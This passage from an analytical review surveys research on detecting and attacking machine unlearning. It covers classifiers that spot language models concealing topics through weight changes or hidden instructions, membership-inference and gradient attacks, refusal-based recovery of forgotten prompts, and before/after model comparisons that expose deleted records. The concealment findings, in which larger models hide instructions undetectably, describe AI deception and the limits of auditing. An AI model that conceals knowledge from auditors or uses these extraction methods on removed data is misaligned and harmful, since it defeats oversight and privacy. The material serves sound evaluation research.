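Both groups can tell a model with altered weights from the original. They disagree about whether the classifier has found a sign of the protection itself or just a model that writes worse. If it has only found worse writing, a developer could hide the protection by training the model more carefully, and any clumsily trained model would set off a false alarm.

Ashok and colleagues criticise Chen and colleagues on this point. They argue that the unlearned models may have been easy to identify because unlearning had ruined their fluency. Their own measurements suggest that this could happen. They used perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model:

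perplexity = exp[−(ln p(t₁) + ln p(t₂) + … + ln p(t_T)) / T]

Each probability depends on the tokens before it, and T is the length of the text. A perplexity of 4 means the text was about as hard to predict as a series of choices among four equally likely tokens. Stories from the models with concealment in their weights had an average perplexity of 5.57, compared with 4.01 for the models with hidden instructions. They also contained fewer distinct three-word sequences, with an average of 228 compared with 314. Ashok and colleagues conclude that changing the weights made the models less fluent and more repetitive.

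But these differences are too small to explain the classifier's accuracy of 98 per cent. The perplexities varied widely around the two averages, with spreads of 5.48 and 3.95. If these spreads are standard deviations across stories and the values roughly follow bell curves, a test based on perplexity alone would be right about 56 per cent of the time, and one based on distinct three-word sequences about 60 per cent. Combining the two would not help much. These are rough estimates because real perplexities are lopsided, but the classifier must have used other features of the text as well.

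One of those features might be the style of the other training data. Ashok and colleagues trained all their weight-based concealers partly on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with mostly short answers, to preserve the models' ordinary abilities. The unaltered models didn't get this training. A classifier could therefore have learned to recognise models fine-tuned on Alpaca, and it would then do well on new concealers and new topics because all the concealers had been trained on Alpaca. The count of distinct sequences is also consistent with this, since a shorter story has fewer of them even without repetition. A model fine-tuned only on Alpaca would be the obvious control, but the paper's only honest models are the unaltered originals.

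There is better evidence against the damage explanation for RMU. Chen and colleagues measured the perplexity of answers from Yi-34B before and after RMU, using GPT-2, a much older model, to compute the probabilities. On unrelated questions, they describe the shifts as subtle, yet their classifier could still detect unlearning.

*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) gives similar evidence. It scored how well models kept their ordinary abilities after unlearning hazardous biology. The readability score was 5.53 for the original model, 7.15 after RMU, 1.71 after NPO and 0 after plain gradient ascent. By this measure, NPO and gradient ascent badly damaged the model's writing, but RMU did not.

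I would not rely much on the exact scores. Unlearning should not make a model's output more readable, yet when the same paper tested the removal of books, even gradient ascent scored higher than the original model (3.13 compared with 2.33), so the scoring probably reflects something other than preserved ability. Still, the low NPO score suggests that damage could explain much of what a detector finds after NPO, whereas the trace of RMU seems to need another explanation.

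Hidden instructions provide a third kind of evidence. They didn't make the models less fluent, and on the smaller models the classifier still beat chance when trained on stories from the same model. Ashok and colleagues take this as a sign that concealment changes a model's writing in ways other than making it worse. The writing does seem to change in some other way, but concealment may not be the cause. The comparison model had no added instruction, so the classifier may have been detecting the presence of any instruction. A model with a harmless hidden instruction, such as one about formatting dates, would have made a better comparison.

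There is good evidence that detection doesn't depend entirely on bad writing, but much less that the other signs of modification are specific to protections. This is because the classifiers learned to distinguish altered models from their originals, and ordinary fine-tuning also alters a model.

### Why size has opposite effects

The two papers' findings about large models differ, but they concern different protections. Chen and colleagues changed the weights and found that larger models were easier to detect. *Seamless Deception* is subtitled *Larger Language Models Are Better Knowledge Concealers*, but the failures that Ashok and colleagues found in large models all involved hidden instructions.

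Ashok and colleagues separated the two in a test on Qwen3, a family of models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The classifier reliably detected DPO at every size, but its accuracy on hidden instructions declined as the models grew. They did not test concealment in the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model or the GPT models, so their work provides no direct evidence about weight changes at that scale.

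They don't explain why hidden instructions are harder to detect in larger models, though they conjecture that hiding them is one of the abilities that emerge as models grow. A simpler possibility is that larger models follow instructions more precisely. A small model told not to discuss athletes may become cautious in general, while a large one can write a story about a lighthouse exactly as it would have without the instruction. If so, the trace disappears because the instruction affects only the outputs it was meant to affect.

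On Llama3-70B and the three GPT models, the classifier gave every story the same label, so its accuracy on a balanced test was 50%, no better than guessing. Larger classifiers, with up to 70 billion parameters, did not help. This shows that the classifier learned nothing useful from the stories, but a different method might still find something. The experiment used only text and did not examine probabilities.

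### Judging an unfamiliar model

A detector of this kind has to be trained on models already known to be modified or unmodified. Training is easiest with the original and modified versions of the model being tested, but anyone who has both can compare them directly without a detector. An outsider testing an unfamiliar model has to train the detector on other models, and it may not work on the new one.

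The transfer results are encouraging for changes to the weights. Ashok and colleagues' detector transferred across models and topics at the same time. They say that Chen and colleagues had not tested transfer between models, but they cite a 2025 workshop version of that work. The later conference presentation reports such a test for RMU, and detectors trained on one model's activations remained accurate on others. However, the detectors in these tests had been trained on examples of the same kind of modification, and a developer may use an unpublished method.

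Collecting more text does not make a detector reliable on an unfamiliar model. Ashok and colleagues suggest that an auditor classify many outputs and go with the majority. If a detector is right about 63 per cent of stories from every model, and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 stories is right more than 99 per cent of the time. But 63 per cent could be the average for a detector that correctly flags 80 per cent of stories from modified models and wrongly flags 54 per cent of stories from an unmodified one. The majority vote will then usually flag the unmodified model as modified, and using more stories will make that error more likely.

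Ashok and colleagues ran into an error of this kind with a different test. In 2024, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues had shown that a model that has just lied answers a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions in a recognisable way. Ashok and colleagues put the same questions to models that were hiding a topic, and trained a simple classifier on the answers of every model except the one under test. The classifier wrongly labelled the unmodified Llama3-70B, a well-known model, as concealing something. This single error doesn't establish how often such errors happen.

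Ordinary fine-tuning is likely to cause many more false alarms. People adapt open models for customer service, medicine, other languages and fiction, and each adaptation changes how the model writes. If few of these models have had knowledge removed, most flags could be false alarms, as with the rare protected photographs in the first section. The accuracies in the table do not help estimate how often a detector would flag a harmless adaptation.

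Ashok and colleagues avoided dangerous topics such as weapons because developers had probably already trained the models to behave differently on those topics. Their "unmodified" models therefore already had safety changes, and the detector learned to recognise one more. An outsider can safely assume that a company has trained its commercial chatbot to refuse some requests, so a detector would be informative only if it could reveal a further change, such as the removal of a particular body of knowledge. It would need examples of chatbots with ordinary safety training and no such removal.

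Access to the weights makes some of this easier. Someone who runs a model on their own computer decides what instructions it gets, so a company's hidden instruction can't affect the answers. Ashok and colleagues recommend this kind of access for auditors, who then only have to look for changes to the weights, which the detectors find much more easily than hidden instructions. Customers of a hosted service can't rule out a hidden instruction this way.

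## Finding which inputs are protected from a single model

An attacker who knows that someone modified a model still has to work out which inputs the change protects. Without the original model, the attacker can only test candidate inputs and judge whether the change removed the model's knowledge of each one or the model never had it. These cases can look alike: if a language model gives a vague answer about a novelist, the developer may have removed information about that novelist, or the novelist may just be obscure.

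In published tests, the success rates of such attacks range from no better than guessing to 100 per cent. The highest rates occur when the attacker has the model's weights or the model refuses questions about the protected subject. In nearly all of the published tests, the attacker starts with a list of candidates that is guaranteed to include the right one.

### Forgotten or never seen

Ordinary membership inference compares models that trained on an item with models that didn't. A model that trained on the item and then unlearned it belongs to neither group, and its scores may not resemble either. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, therefore changed the comparison:

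likelihood ratio = p(score | forgotten) / p(score | never seen)

The attacker estimates the two probabilities from two sets of comparison models: those that were trained on the item and then unlearned it, and those that were never trained on it. If unlearning worked perfectly, the two sets would give the same scores, the ratio would always be 1, and no attacker could do better than a coin flip. Other researchers call this test U-LiRA because it adapts the likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues to unlearning.

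U-LiRA makes this comparison separately for each item. In an invented example, the score is the log-odds that an image classifier gives to the correct label, ln[p/(1 − p)]. For a clear photograph of a dog, models trained without it average 4 and models that unlearned it average 2. For a blurred photograph, the averages are 2 and 0. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

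Suppose the model under attack scores 2 on one of these photographs. An attacker who pools the two photographs' scores learns nothing, because a score of 2 is equally common among forgotten and unseen photographs. An attacker who knows which photograph it is can learn from the score. For the clear photograph, a score of 2 is e², or about 7.4, times as probable if the model forgot it as if the model never saw it. For the blurred one, the score is 7.4 times as probable if the model never saw it.

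Hayes and colleagues tested two of the best unlearning methods of the time with a common attack that applies one rule to all items. It was right less than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Their item-by-item attack was right more than 70 per cent of the time. They found a similar gap for image classifiers and for PaLM 2, a Google language model. Researchers who had tested their unlearning methods only with the weaker attack had therefore overestimated how much privacy the methods gave.

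Protection also varies widely between items, which the averages don't show. Models unlearn some items faster than others, so a developer who stops when the average looks right will leave some items poorly protected. Some methods made certain items easier to identify than before unlearning. With the two leading methods, more than half of the training items that nobody had asked to remove also became easier to recognise as training data.

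To use U-LiRA, an attacker must know how the developer trained the model and how the unlearning worked, have similar data, and be able to repeat the whole process many times. The method is therefore more useful to developers who want to test their own unlearning than to outsiders, few of whom could train even one model comparable to a large commercial chatbot.

### The length of the candidate list

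As in the first section's example with photographs, most flags can be false alarms when few items are protected. This happens even with a very accurate test. Suppose that 100 items out of a million are protected, and that a test flags 99 per cent of the protected items and 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 99 protected items and 9,999 unprotected ones:

precision = 99 / (99 + 9,999) = 0.0098

Only about 1 per cent of the flagged items are protected. For half of them to be protected, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.01 per cent. The test still reduces a million candidates to about ten thousand, which may be enough for an attacker who can check them another way.

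Now suppose the attacker has a list of five items and knows that one is protected. On average, the same test flags 0.99 protected items and 0.04 unprotected ones, so about 96 per cent of its flags are correct. This share is higher only because the attacker started with much better information. A journalist who suspects that a company removed one of five politicians from its model might be in this position, but someone checking every name in an encyclopedia is not.

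### Loss and gradients

The simplest measurement is the model's loss on each candidate, which for a text is the average of −ln p over its tokens. Unlearning usually raises the loss on protected items, so an attacker might look for items with an unusually high loss.

Finding protected inputs from a single model works badly. *UNO* (2025), a paper on unlearning in image generators, reports a loss-based test of whether a picture came from a forgotten or a retained class. The best possible attacker using this measure would be right about 53 per cent of the time. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the test caught only 1 to 4 per cent of its targets. But as Hayes and colleagues argue, the failure of a weak attack is poor evidence that a stronger one would fail.

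The identification rate of up to 99 per cent that Deepak and colleagues achieved across 258 models, described in the first section, depends on having the model's weights, so it does not by itself show that language models are much easier to attack. *FUMA*, an earlier student version of the same work by Mou, Deepak and colleagues, lists the results by level of access. Each model was a copy of Llama-2-7B that had forgotten a single question and its answer, about either a fictional author or a real public figure. The attacker received five questions, exactly one of which the model had forgotten, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

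| What the attacker measures | Access needed | Correct, questions on mixed topics | Correct, questions on one topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers, as judged by GPT-4 | Text | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Loss on the question | Probabilities | 19.8% | 14.8% |
| Loss over several sampled answers | Probabilities | 22.7% | 20.7% |
| Size of the gradient | Weights | 40.5% | 34.6% |
| Gradient in the adapter layers relative to the other layers | Weights, with separate adapters | 99.0% | 99.0% |

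The benchmark used 101 models, so chance alone would typically move a 20 per cent score by about four points. None of the text or loss results is clearly better than guessing.

The gradient for a question measures how strongly training on that question would change the model's weights. Mou and colleagues suggest that it works better than loss because questions differ in difficulty. A forgotten question may have a lower loss than an obscure one that the model never knew. But unlearning raises the loss on one question without changing it on similar ones, which creates a local bump, and the gradient measures how steep the loss is there. If this explanation is right, the gradient depends less on how hard the question was originally, so it partly solves the problem that U-LiRA solves with comparison models.

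The best attack also worked on longer lists. With 1,000 candidates, it ranked the forgotten question first for 98 per cent of the models, while the loss-based attack never did. False alarms must have been much rarer than in the example with a million items, because if 1 per cent of ordinary questions had looked as suspicious as the forgotten one, about ten of the other 999 would have ranked above it. In another test, the attacker knew only the general scope of the data, which contained 2,878 questions, and found the right one for 27 of 30 models.

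These attackers still knew that the model had forgotten exactly one question. A ranking has a top item even if the model has forgotten nothing, so the results don't show how often the attack would wrongly flag an unmodified model.

The 99 per cent figure also depends on how the developer made the change. Mou and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model with little compute by adding small sets of new weights, called adapters, and leaving the original weights unchanged. If the developer publishes the adapters separately, an attacker knows where the change is and can compare the gradient there with the gradient elsewhere. Using only gradients from the other layers, the method identified the right question in just 33 per cent of cases.

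Mou and colleagues found that adapter size made no difference and take this as a sign that the attack would also work on models without adapters. I don't think that follows, because even the smallest adapter reveals where to look. They acknowledge that they did not test full fine-tuning. A developer can also merge the adapters into the main weights before publishing a model, and the attacker might then have little more than the plain gradient, which achieved 35 to 41 per cent.

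The published abstract mentions four unlearning methods, but the experiments in the student version all use gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the protected question with ordinary training on the retain set. The developers had to train on the protected question about 600 times, because with less training the models tended to give the original answer. More training made the forgotten question stand out further, as did a larger forget set. With 20 forgotten questions on a topic instead of one, the attack's average lead over the runner-up grew about twentyfold.

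Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson (2025), in *REMIND*, extracted more information from the loss without using the weights. They measured the loss on each candidate text and on slight rewordings of it, then trained a classifier on the pattern of losses. The loss varied less across wordings of forgotten texts than across wordings of retained or unseen texts.

This looks like the opposite of the finding by Mou and colleagues that the loss around a forgotten question is unusually sharp. The unlearning methods probably explain the difference. Several of the models Cohen and colleagues tested had gone through RMU or a variant of it. RMU pushes the representations of all protected texts towards the same point, so a slight rewording should matter little. Gradient difference, applied to a single question, is supposed to leave neighbouring questions unchanged. An attacker who doesn't know which unlearning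 method was used may not know which pattern to look for.

Cohen and colleagues report their results mainly as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen forgotten item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other item. Random guessing would score 0.5. Their classifier averaged 0.81, compared with 0.49 for loss alone. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it caught about 29 per cent of the forgotten texts, and 17 per cent when the researchers paraphrased them. In the example with a million items, catching 29 of the 100 protected ones would also produce 9,999 false alarms.

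The average combines very different results. On the WMDP hazardous-knowledge data, the AUC was about 0.95 for Llama-3-8B after RMU. It was between 0.54 and 0.58 for a Llama-2-7B model trained to forget 5% of a set of fictional authors, and between 0.56 and 0.60 for one trained to forget books.

The WMDP results may be inflated. That benchmark has no set of comparable unseen texts, so Cohen and colleagues used its test set instead. If the test items differ in form from the forgotten texts, a classifier could separate the two without relying on any effect of unlearning. Running the same classifier on the original model would show how much of the separation existed before unlearning, but the reported results cover only unlearned models.

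The attacker needs the model's loss on texts the attacker chooses and up to 1,000 labeled examples to train the classifier, although Cohen and colleagues call their method black-box.

### Statistics of the logits

Loss uses only the probabilities of the tokens in the candidate text. The logits also show how the model scores every alternative. Researchers had a chance to try using logits in SVELA, a contest held by an Italian evaluation campaign in 2026. The organisers fine-tuned two small language models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on facts about invented people. They then used five unlearning methods to make the models forget some of these facts. The data set has 20 questions about each of 1,000 people, such as where they were born or what prizes they won. It covers five languages, and the contest used four of them.

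Contestants had to classify each item as retained by a model, forgotten by it or never in its training data. One task used models that had forgotten everything about certain people, and the other used models that had forgotten only particular facts, so a model might have lost someone's email address but retained details of their career. Contestants could train their classifiers on about 900 labelled questions, and the organisers tested the classifiers on people who did not appear in that data.

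Berta and Cerquitelli, in *Eraserhead at SVELA*, summarised the logits at each step of the model's answer with simple statistics such as their average, spread and entropy. Munis, Sabato and colleagues, in *MALTO at SVELA*, added measurements from inside the network. Most of them were of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others. Both approaches need more access than a hosted service usually gives.

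The contest scored entries by macro-F1. The F1 score for one category combines precision, the share of flagged items that belong to the category, with recall, the share of the category's items that get flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average over the three categories, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Entry | Whole people, 1B / 3B model | Single facts, 1B / 3B model |
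|---|---|---|
| Official baseline | 0.281 / 0.286 | 0.265 / 0.271 |
| Berta and Cerquitelli | 0.318 / 0.328 | 0.288 / 0.284 |
| Munis and colleagues | 0.336 / 0.353 | 0.323 / 0.323 |

Random guessing would do about as well as the two entries, although both beat the baseline and Berta and Cerquitelli conclude that confidence patterns are a useful signal. If a contestant ignores the model and guesses each category as often as it occurs, the precision, recall and F1 for each category all equal its share of the items. The three shares add up to 1, so the macro-F1 is about 0.33, whatever the shares are. Contestants could have estimated the shares from the labelled questions, provided the test questions had a similar mix.

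By that standard, Berta and Cerquitelli found no usable signal, and the best result from Munis and colleagues is only 0.02 above guessing. The baseline scored even lower because it did well on retained items but poorly on the other two categories. A classifier that labeled everything "retained" would score about 0.26 on the mix of categories in the training data.

One likely reason for these low scores is that the classifiers had no comparison for each item. They were trained on some people and tested on others, with no measure of how confident the model would have been about those others if it had never seen them. U-LiRA gets that measure from its comparison models. SVELA was also a hard test because a model can't infer an invented person's birthplace from its other training data. Once the model has properly forgotten the birthplace, it should behave much as if it had never seen that fact.

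### The missing class in an image classifier

Entropy has worked better in a different setting, where the developer removes a whole class from an image classifier. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the missing class without any training images. Their attack generates an artificial image for each label, trying to make the classifier as confident in that label as possible, then measures the confidence and entropy of the output. The images look like random noise to a person, but the classifier is still highly confident in the ones generated for retained classes. For a forgotten class, its confidence stays lower and its entropy higher.

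Zheng and colleagues tested the entropy attack on four standard collections of small pictures, each with ten classes. Two contain digits, one clothing, and one animals and vehicles. When one class was missing, the attack correctly labelled 98.5 per cent of classes as forgotten or retained if the attacker had the weights, and 76.7 per cent if the attacker had only the output probabilities. The researchers compare these figures with 50 per cent for random guessing.

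That comparison is too generous. If one class in ten is missing, an attacker who calls every class "retained" scores 90 per cent without finding the missing one. The black-box attack scored lower than this, but it may still have been of some use. An attack that flags the missing class along with two retained ones scores 80 per cent, but it narrows ten candidates to three. The overall accuracy doesn't show how often the missing class was among those flagged. When three classes were missing, the entropy attack scored 89 per cent with the weights and 74 per cent without them, compared with 70 per cent for calling every class "retained".

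The white-box result is much stronger. The entropy attack labelled every class correctly, even on models that the researchers had retrained from scratch without the missing class. A classifier that has an output for "ship" but has never trained on a picture of a ship reveals that ships are missing. This fits the earlier finding from *Boundary Unlearning* that a retrained model is less certain about pictures from the removed class. Such a model still counts as perfectly private by the standard of Hayes and colleagues, because it never saw the removed items. So for whole classes, making an unlearned model behave exactly like a retrained one doesn't hide what the developer removed.

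Zheng and colleagues point out that an attacker who has some pictures of every class hardly needs this method, since the attacker can show them to the classifier and see which ones it gets wrong. The attack matters more when the training pictures are private, as they might be in a face-recognition system where each class is a person. Such a system could have thousands of classes, but these experiments had ten. In a test on photographs of house numbers, the white-box attack became much less accurate once more than four of the ten classes were missing.

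Zheng and colleagues tried another white-box approach, which compares the model's final layer with those of small models that the attacker trains on individual classes. It needs some of the retained training data. With one class missing, it was less accurate, at about 92 per cent in its best version, but its accuracy fell less as more classes were missing. *Recalling The Forgotten Class Memberships* describes another attack that works without the original model and recovers the class labels of forgotten items.

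### Refusals as a signal

In experiments by Mou and colleagues, text alone gave almost no help because the models still gave plausible answers to the forgotten questions. Refusals reveal much more. If a clinic's chatbot answers ordinary questions about a patient but refuses questions linking that patient to HIV treatment, the refusal suggests the connection the clinic wanted to hide.

*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an attacker can learn this way. The attacker sees only the model's text, without probabilities, and doesn't have the original model. The attacker tries to find the forgotten entity, such as a person or a linked pair of companies, and then the questions about it that the developer wanted the model to forget.

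Au and colleagues tested three open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three unlearning methods. NPO and DPO appeared in earlier sections. The third method, LUNAR, shifts the model's activations on protected questions towards those it has for questions it can't answer. Au and colleagues describe all three methods as refusal-based. NPO's objective doesn't include refusals, but their NPO models evidently gave answers that read like refusals.

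| Data set | Candidates | Forgotten entity identified | Identified with random questions | Forgotten prompts recovered | Recovered prompts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 71 entities | 100% | 85% | 86% | 68% |
| PISTOL | 552 ordered pairs | 100% | 30% | 95% | 66% |
| TOFU | 223 entities | 100% | 19% | 87% | 58% |

The attack identified the single forgotten entity in every run, using between 500 and 5,000 questions. The column for random questions shows the success rate of an attacker who asked the same number of questions without any strategy. That attacker succeeded 85 per cent of the time on DUSK, so the refusals there were a very clear signal. The other two data sets had many more possible questions.

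A forgotten prompt counted as recovered if another language model judged that a reconstructed prompt was on the same topic, even if the wording differed. Between a third and two fifths of the reconstructed prompts were wrong, mainly because the models also refused some related questions they were not meant to forget. On PISTOL, even asking every possible question identified the right pair in only 89 per cent of runs, because some neighbouring pairs drew as many refusals.

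With DPO and NPO, the attack recovered 97 and 94 per cent of the forgotten prompts, but little more than half of its reconstructions were correct. With LUNAR, it recovered 78 per cent, and 80 per cent of its reconstructions were correct. LUNAR's refusals seem to stay closer to the protected questions, so each refusal reveals more about them, but there are fewer refusals to find.

The attacker needs a lot of information to start. Au and colleagues assume that the attacker has prompts from the retain set, and that the forgotten entity also appears in them. They reason that people and companies have both public and private facts, and that a developer would remove only the private ones. The prompts give the attacker a closed list of candidates that always includes the answer, along with examples of the kinds of question to ask. They accept that the task would be much harder if the forgotten entity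 appeared nowhere in the retained prompts.

An outsider might have no such prompts for a model trained on a company's private records. Public sources would make it easier to draw up a list for a famous person or a well-known hazardous subject, although Au and colleagues leave that to future work.

Every model tested had forgotten either one entity, in the main experiments, or two, in a further set, whereas a real attacker might face a model that had forgotten hundreds or none. With two forgotten entities, the attack ranked both above all other candidates in every run, but it returned exactly two entities in only 26 of 36 runs. On the harder of the TOFU tests, it returned exactly two in only four of nine runs and recovered 59 per cent of the forgotten prompts.

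Au and colleagues expect the same weakness wherever developers train a model to treat chosen inputs differently, but they tested only unlearning. With a commercial chatbot that refuses many kinds of request, an attacker would see many refusals unrelated to a newly protected topic. None of the three data sets covered this situation.

The most useful result for developers may be that standard forgetting scores did not predict how many of the forgotten prompts an attacker could identify. One common score, ROUGE-1, measures how many words the model's answer shares with the original answer. NPO models on PISTOL scored exactly 0, the best possible result, but the attack still recovered 96 per cent of the prompts they were supposed to forget. Across the nine combinations of method and data set, the correlation between this score and the share of prompts recovered is close to zero (about 0.06), though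 nine points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. A developer who checks only that the model no longer gives the answer could publish a model with a perfect score from which an outsider can still work out which questions it was meant to forget.

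## Comparing a model before and after the change

An attacker who has only the modified model can't easily tell a forgotten item from one the model never knew. Having the original model largely solves this problem, because it shows how well the model did on the same item before the change. Comparing the two versions cancels most of what they share and leaves mostly the effects of the modification.

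In an invented example, a hospital trains a classifier on patient records and later retrains it without some of them. An attacker wants to know whether a certain record was among those removed. The score is the log-odds that the classifier gives to the correct label. It depends on how easy the record is to classify, on a bonus of 1 if the model trained on that record, and on random noise. The record is equally easy in both versions, so that part drops out of the difference:

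score before − score after = training bonus + noise

Suppose easiness varies between records with a standard deviation of 2, while the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3. Suppose also that half of the records the attacker tries were deleted and the hospital never used the other half. The attacker can then classify a record correctly about 60 per cent of the time using the earlier version's score alone, and about 95 per cent of the time using the difference.

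The comparison works only if the two versions are otherwise alike. If the hospital also added new patients, or started the retraining from different random weights, many other answers would change too. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1.5, the comparison would be right only 63 per cent of the time.

### Who holds both versions

When a developer edits a public base model and publishes the result, anyone can download both versions. Companies also keep old versions so they can audit or undo an update, which gives engineers and auditors access to both. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on reconstructing deleted text, assumes this kind of access. It also mentions federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model and each may receive every new version.

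A hosted service may offer two dated versions of a model at once. An attacker may also have saved outputs from the old version, as *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) points out. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ordinary case, in which people who ask a company to delete their data have a good reason to query the model before and after, to check that the company did so.

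Someone who has the earlier version's weights also has whatever the developer later removed. If that was knowledge about viruses, they can ask the old model without having to undo any protection. Comparing the two versions is more useful when the secret is what the developer chose to remove, such as whose records a hospital deleted. It can also help when the old model has only partly memorized a text and can't reproduce it without help.

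### Deleted records in classifiers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, were the first to show that deleting a training record from a model can expose that record. They removed one of a model's 5,000 training records and retrained the model from scratch, so the deletion was perfect by the usual standard. Their attacker could query both versions, see the output probabilities, and practise on similar data. The attacker had to distinguish deleted records from records that neither version was trained on.

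The table compares the attack with ordinary membership inference on the original version. The figures are AUCs, so 0.5 means guessing.

| Data | Type of model | Original version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | Decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Accident (traffic accidents) | Decision tree | 0.501 | 0.929 |
| Accident | Small neural network | 0.493 | 0.513 |
| Insta-NY (Instagram check-ins) | Logistic regression | 0.490 | 0.983 |
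| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Image network | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | DenseNet, a larger image network | 0.630 | 0.881 |

Ordinary membership inference failed on the decision trees because they were only about two percentage points more accurate on their training data than on new data. An attacker with a single version had almost no memorisation to detect. Comparing the model before and after the deletion can succeed in such cases because it requires only that the model's answer for the deleted record changes.

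Chen and colleagues conclude that their attack is relatively independent of how much a model has memorised, though it does depend heavily on the type of model. On the accident data, the tree and the neural network had similar gaps between training and test accuracy, yet the attack worked very well on the tree and hardly at all on the neural network. They suggest that trees are exposed because removing one record can change their branches. The noise described in the hospital example may also protect neural networks, since retraining one from a new random start changes its answers even if nobody has deleted a record.

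Most companies would not retrain a model for every deletion request. Deleting ten of the 5,000 records at once lowered the attack's AUC for logistic regression on the check-in data from 0.972 to 0.842. The AUC was still at least 0.84 when the model went through up to ten separate deletions between the attacker's two queries. The attack was also weaker against SISA, which trains several smaller models on separate parts of the data and averages their answers, because each record affects only one of the models.

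The attacker's practice data did not have to match the target's data closely. With decision trees, practising on New York check-ins and attacking a Los Angeles model gave an AUC of 0.931, compared with 0.944 when both came from New York. Access to the model's output probabilities mattered much more. One defence that Chen and colleagues tried, returning only the top label, reduced the attack to roughly the level of guessing.

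### Deleted texts

Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, tried a similar comparison on language models with 1.3 and 1.4 billion parameters. They had fine-tuned the models to guess the age or income group of a comment's author. AI agents wrote the comments for this purpose, so the models couldn't have seen them in earlier training.

In the strictest test, the attacker had a text, its correct label and one score from each version of the model. Du and colleagues counted how many texts the attacker correctly identified while making only one mistake. With 64 texts under test, the best averages for the 1.4-billion-parameter model were 27.6 after full retraining, 21.8 after NPO and 18.2 after gradient ascent, compared with about two for a random ranking.

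Full retraining removes a text most thoroughly, but here it also exposed the deleted texts most to an attacker with both versions of the model. The retrained model behaves as if it had never been trained on the text, so the gap between the versions reflects everything the original had memorized about it. A method that removes only part of what was memorized produces a smaller gap.

Those figures use whichever of three scores worked best for each method. Cross-entropy loss gave the 27.6 for retraining but identified only 4.7 texts for gradient ascent. An attacker who doesn't know how the developer removed the texts wouldn't know which score to use, and could do little better than chance.

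The attacker in these tests already had the whole text. Wu and colleagues (in a paper also circulated as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*) tested whether an attacker with only the first half of a deleted text could recover the rest. This attacker could also see the probabilities that both versions of the model assigned to each possible next token. The table shows the percentage of deleted texts whose second half the attacker recovered exactly.

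| Data | Phi-1.5, earlier version only | Phi-1.5, both versions | Llama2-7B, earlier version only | Llama2-7B, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 10.1% | 22.4% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU | 7.0% | 12.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP | 6.9% | 19.2% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Wu and colleagues produced the later version by what the paper calls exact unlearning. They had fine-tuned a pretrained model on the whole data set, then went back to the pretrained model and fine-tuned it again without the 10 per cent they wanted to remove. The removal is exact for the fine-tuning data, though they did not repeat the pretraining.

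On MUSE, the earlier version of Llama2-7B could complete 38 per cent of the texts without the comparison, which added about five percentage points. With Phi-1.5, a smaller model, the comparison more than doubled the success rate. Wu and colleagues found that the gain shrinks as the earlier version memorises more. A model that has fully memorised a text can reproduce it without the comparison, so the comparison helps most when the model has only partly memorised the text.

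The attack also has a strength setting, and the best value differed between the two models. Wu and colleagues studied that choice on MUSE, where they could check the results against the deleted texts. An attacker couldn't make that check, so the MUSE figures may be a little optimistic.

Wu and colleagues conclude that exact unlearning can increase leakage, which is true if the attacker kept the earlier version of the model. The retrained model doesn't contain the deleted text, but the attacker can use it as a baseline to more easily extract what the earlier version partly memorized. A company that had never exposed the earlier version would not have this problem.

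An attacker is unlikely to know half of a text, but in some settings a shorter opening might be enough. Wu and colleagues also tested simulated medical records, where an attacker might know a patient's name and date of birth from elsewhere and want the diagnosis. The attack doesn't help someone discover what a developer protected, though, because they must already suspect a particular record.

### Data that nobody deleted

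Deletion can also expose data that stays in the training set. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) had an attacker classify images as deleted, retained or never seen. The attacker could see the model's output probabilities before and after the deletion, knew each image's correct label, and had other images to practise on.

To tell deleted, retained and unseen images apart, an attacker needs both the model's level of confidence and the change in it, because a large change can also occur for an unseen image. In an invented example, the probability of the correct label falls from 0.95 to 0.60 for a deleted image, falls from 0.95 to 0.94 for a retained one, and rises from 0.55 to 0.65 for an unseen one.

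Analysing the two versions together worked better than testing each one separately, though the results varied greatly between data sets. After full retraining of an image classifier, the attack's overall score was 92.5 per cent on TinyImageNet, 80.0 on CIFAR-100 and 59.3 on CINIC-10. An attacker who ran an ordinary membership test on each version and then combined the verdicts scored 83.3, 57.0 and 44.2. Guessing would score about 33.

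Fu and colleagues also measured how many retained TinyImageNet images an attacker would recognise as training data. An ordinary attack on the original version recognised 72.3 per cent of them, and the attack with both versions recognised 94.6 per cent. These figures count only the retained images, so an attack that labelled everything as training data would score 100 per cent. The F1 score for retained images also penalises false alarms, so the 92.7 per cent F1 score for the attack with both versions is better evidence that the attacker could tell retained images from others.

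Chen and colleagues found a much weaker effect in 2020. When they deleted one record and attacked the remaining ones, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.6. The ordinary attack already recognised most of the retained images in the newer experiments, but it was close to guessing on many of the 2020 models. The newer models had probably memorised more of their training data, which would make a before-and-after comparison more revealing.

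Xue and colleagues try to explain the leak with information theory. They use mutual information, written I, which measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

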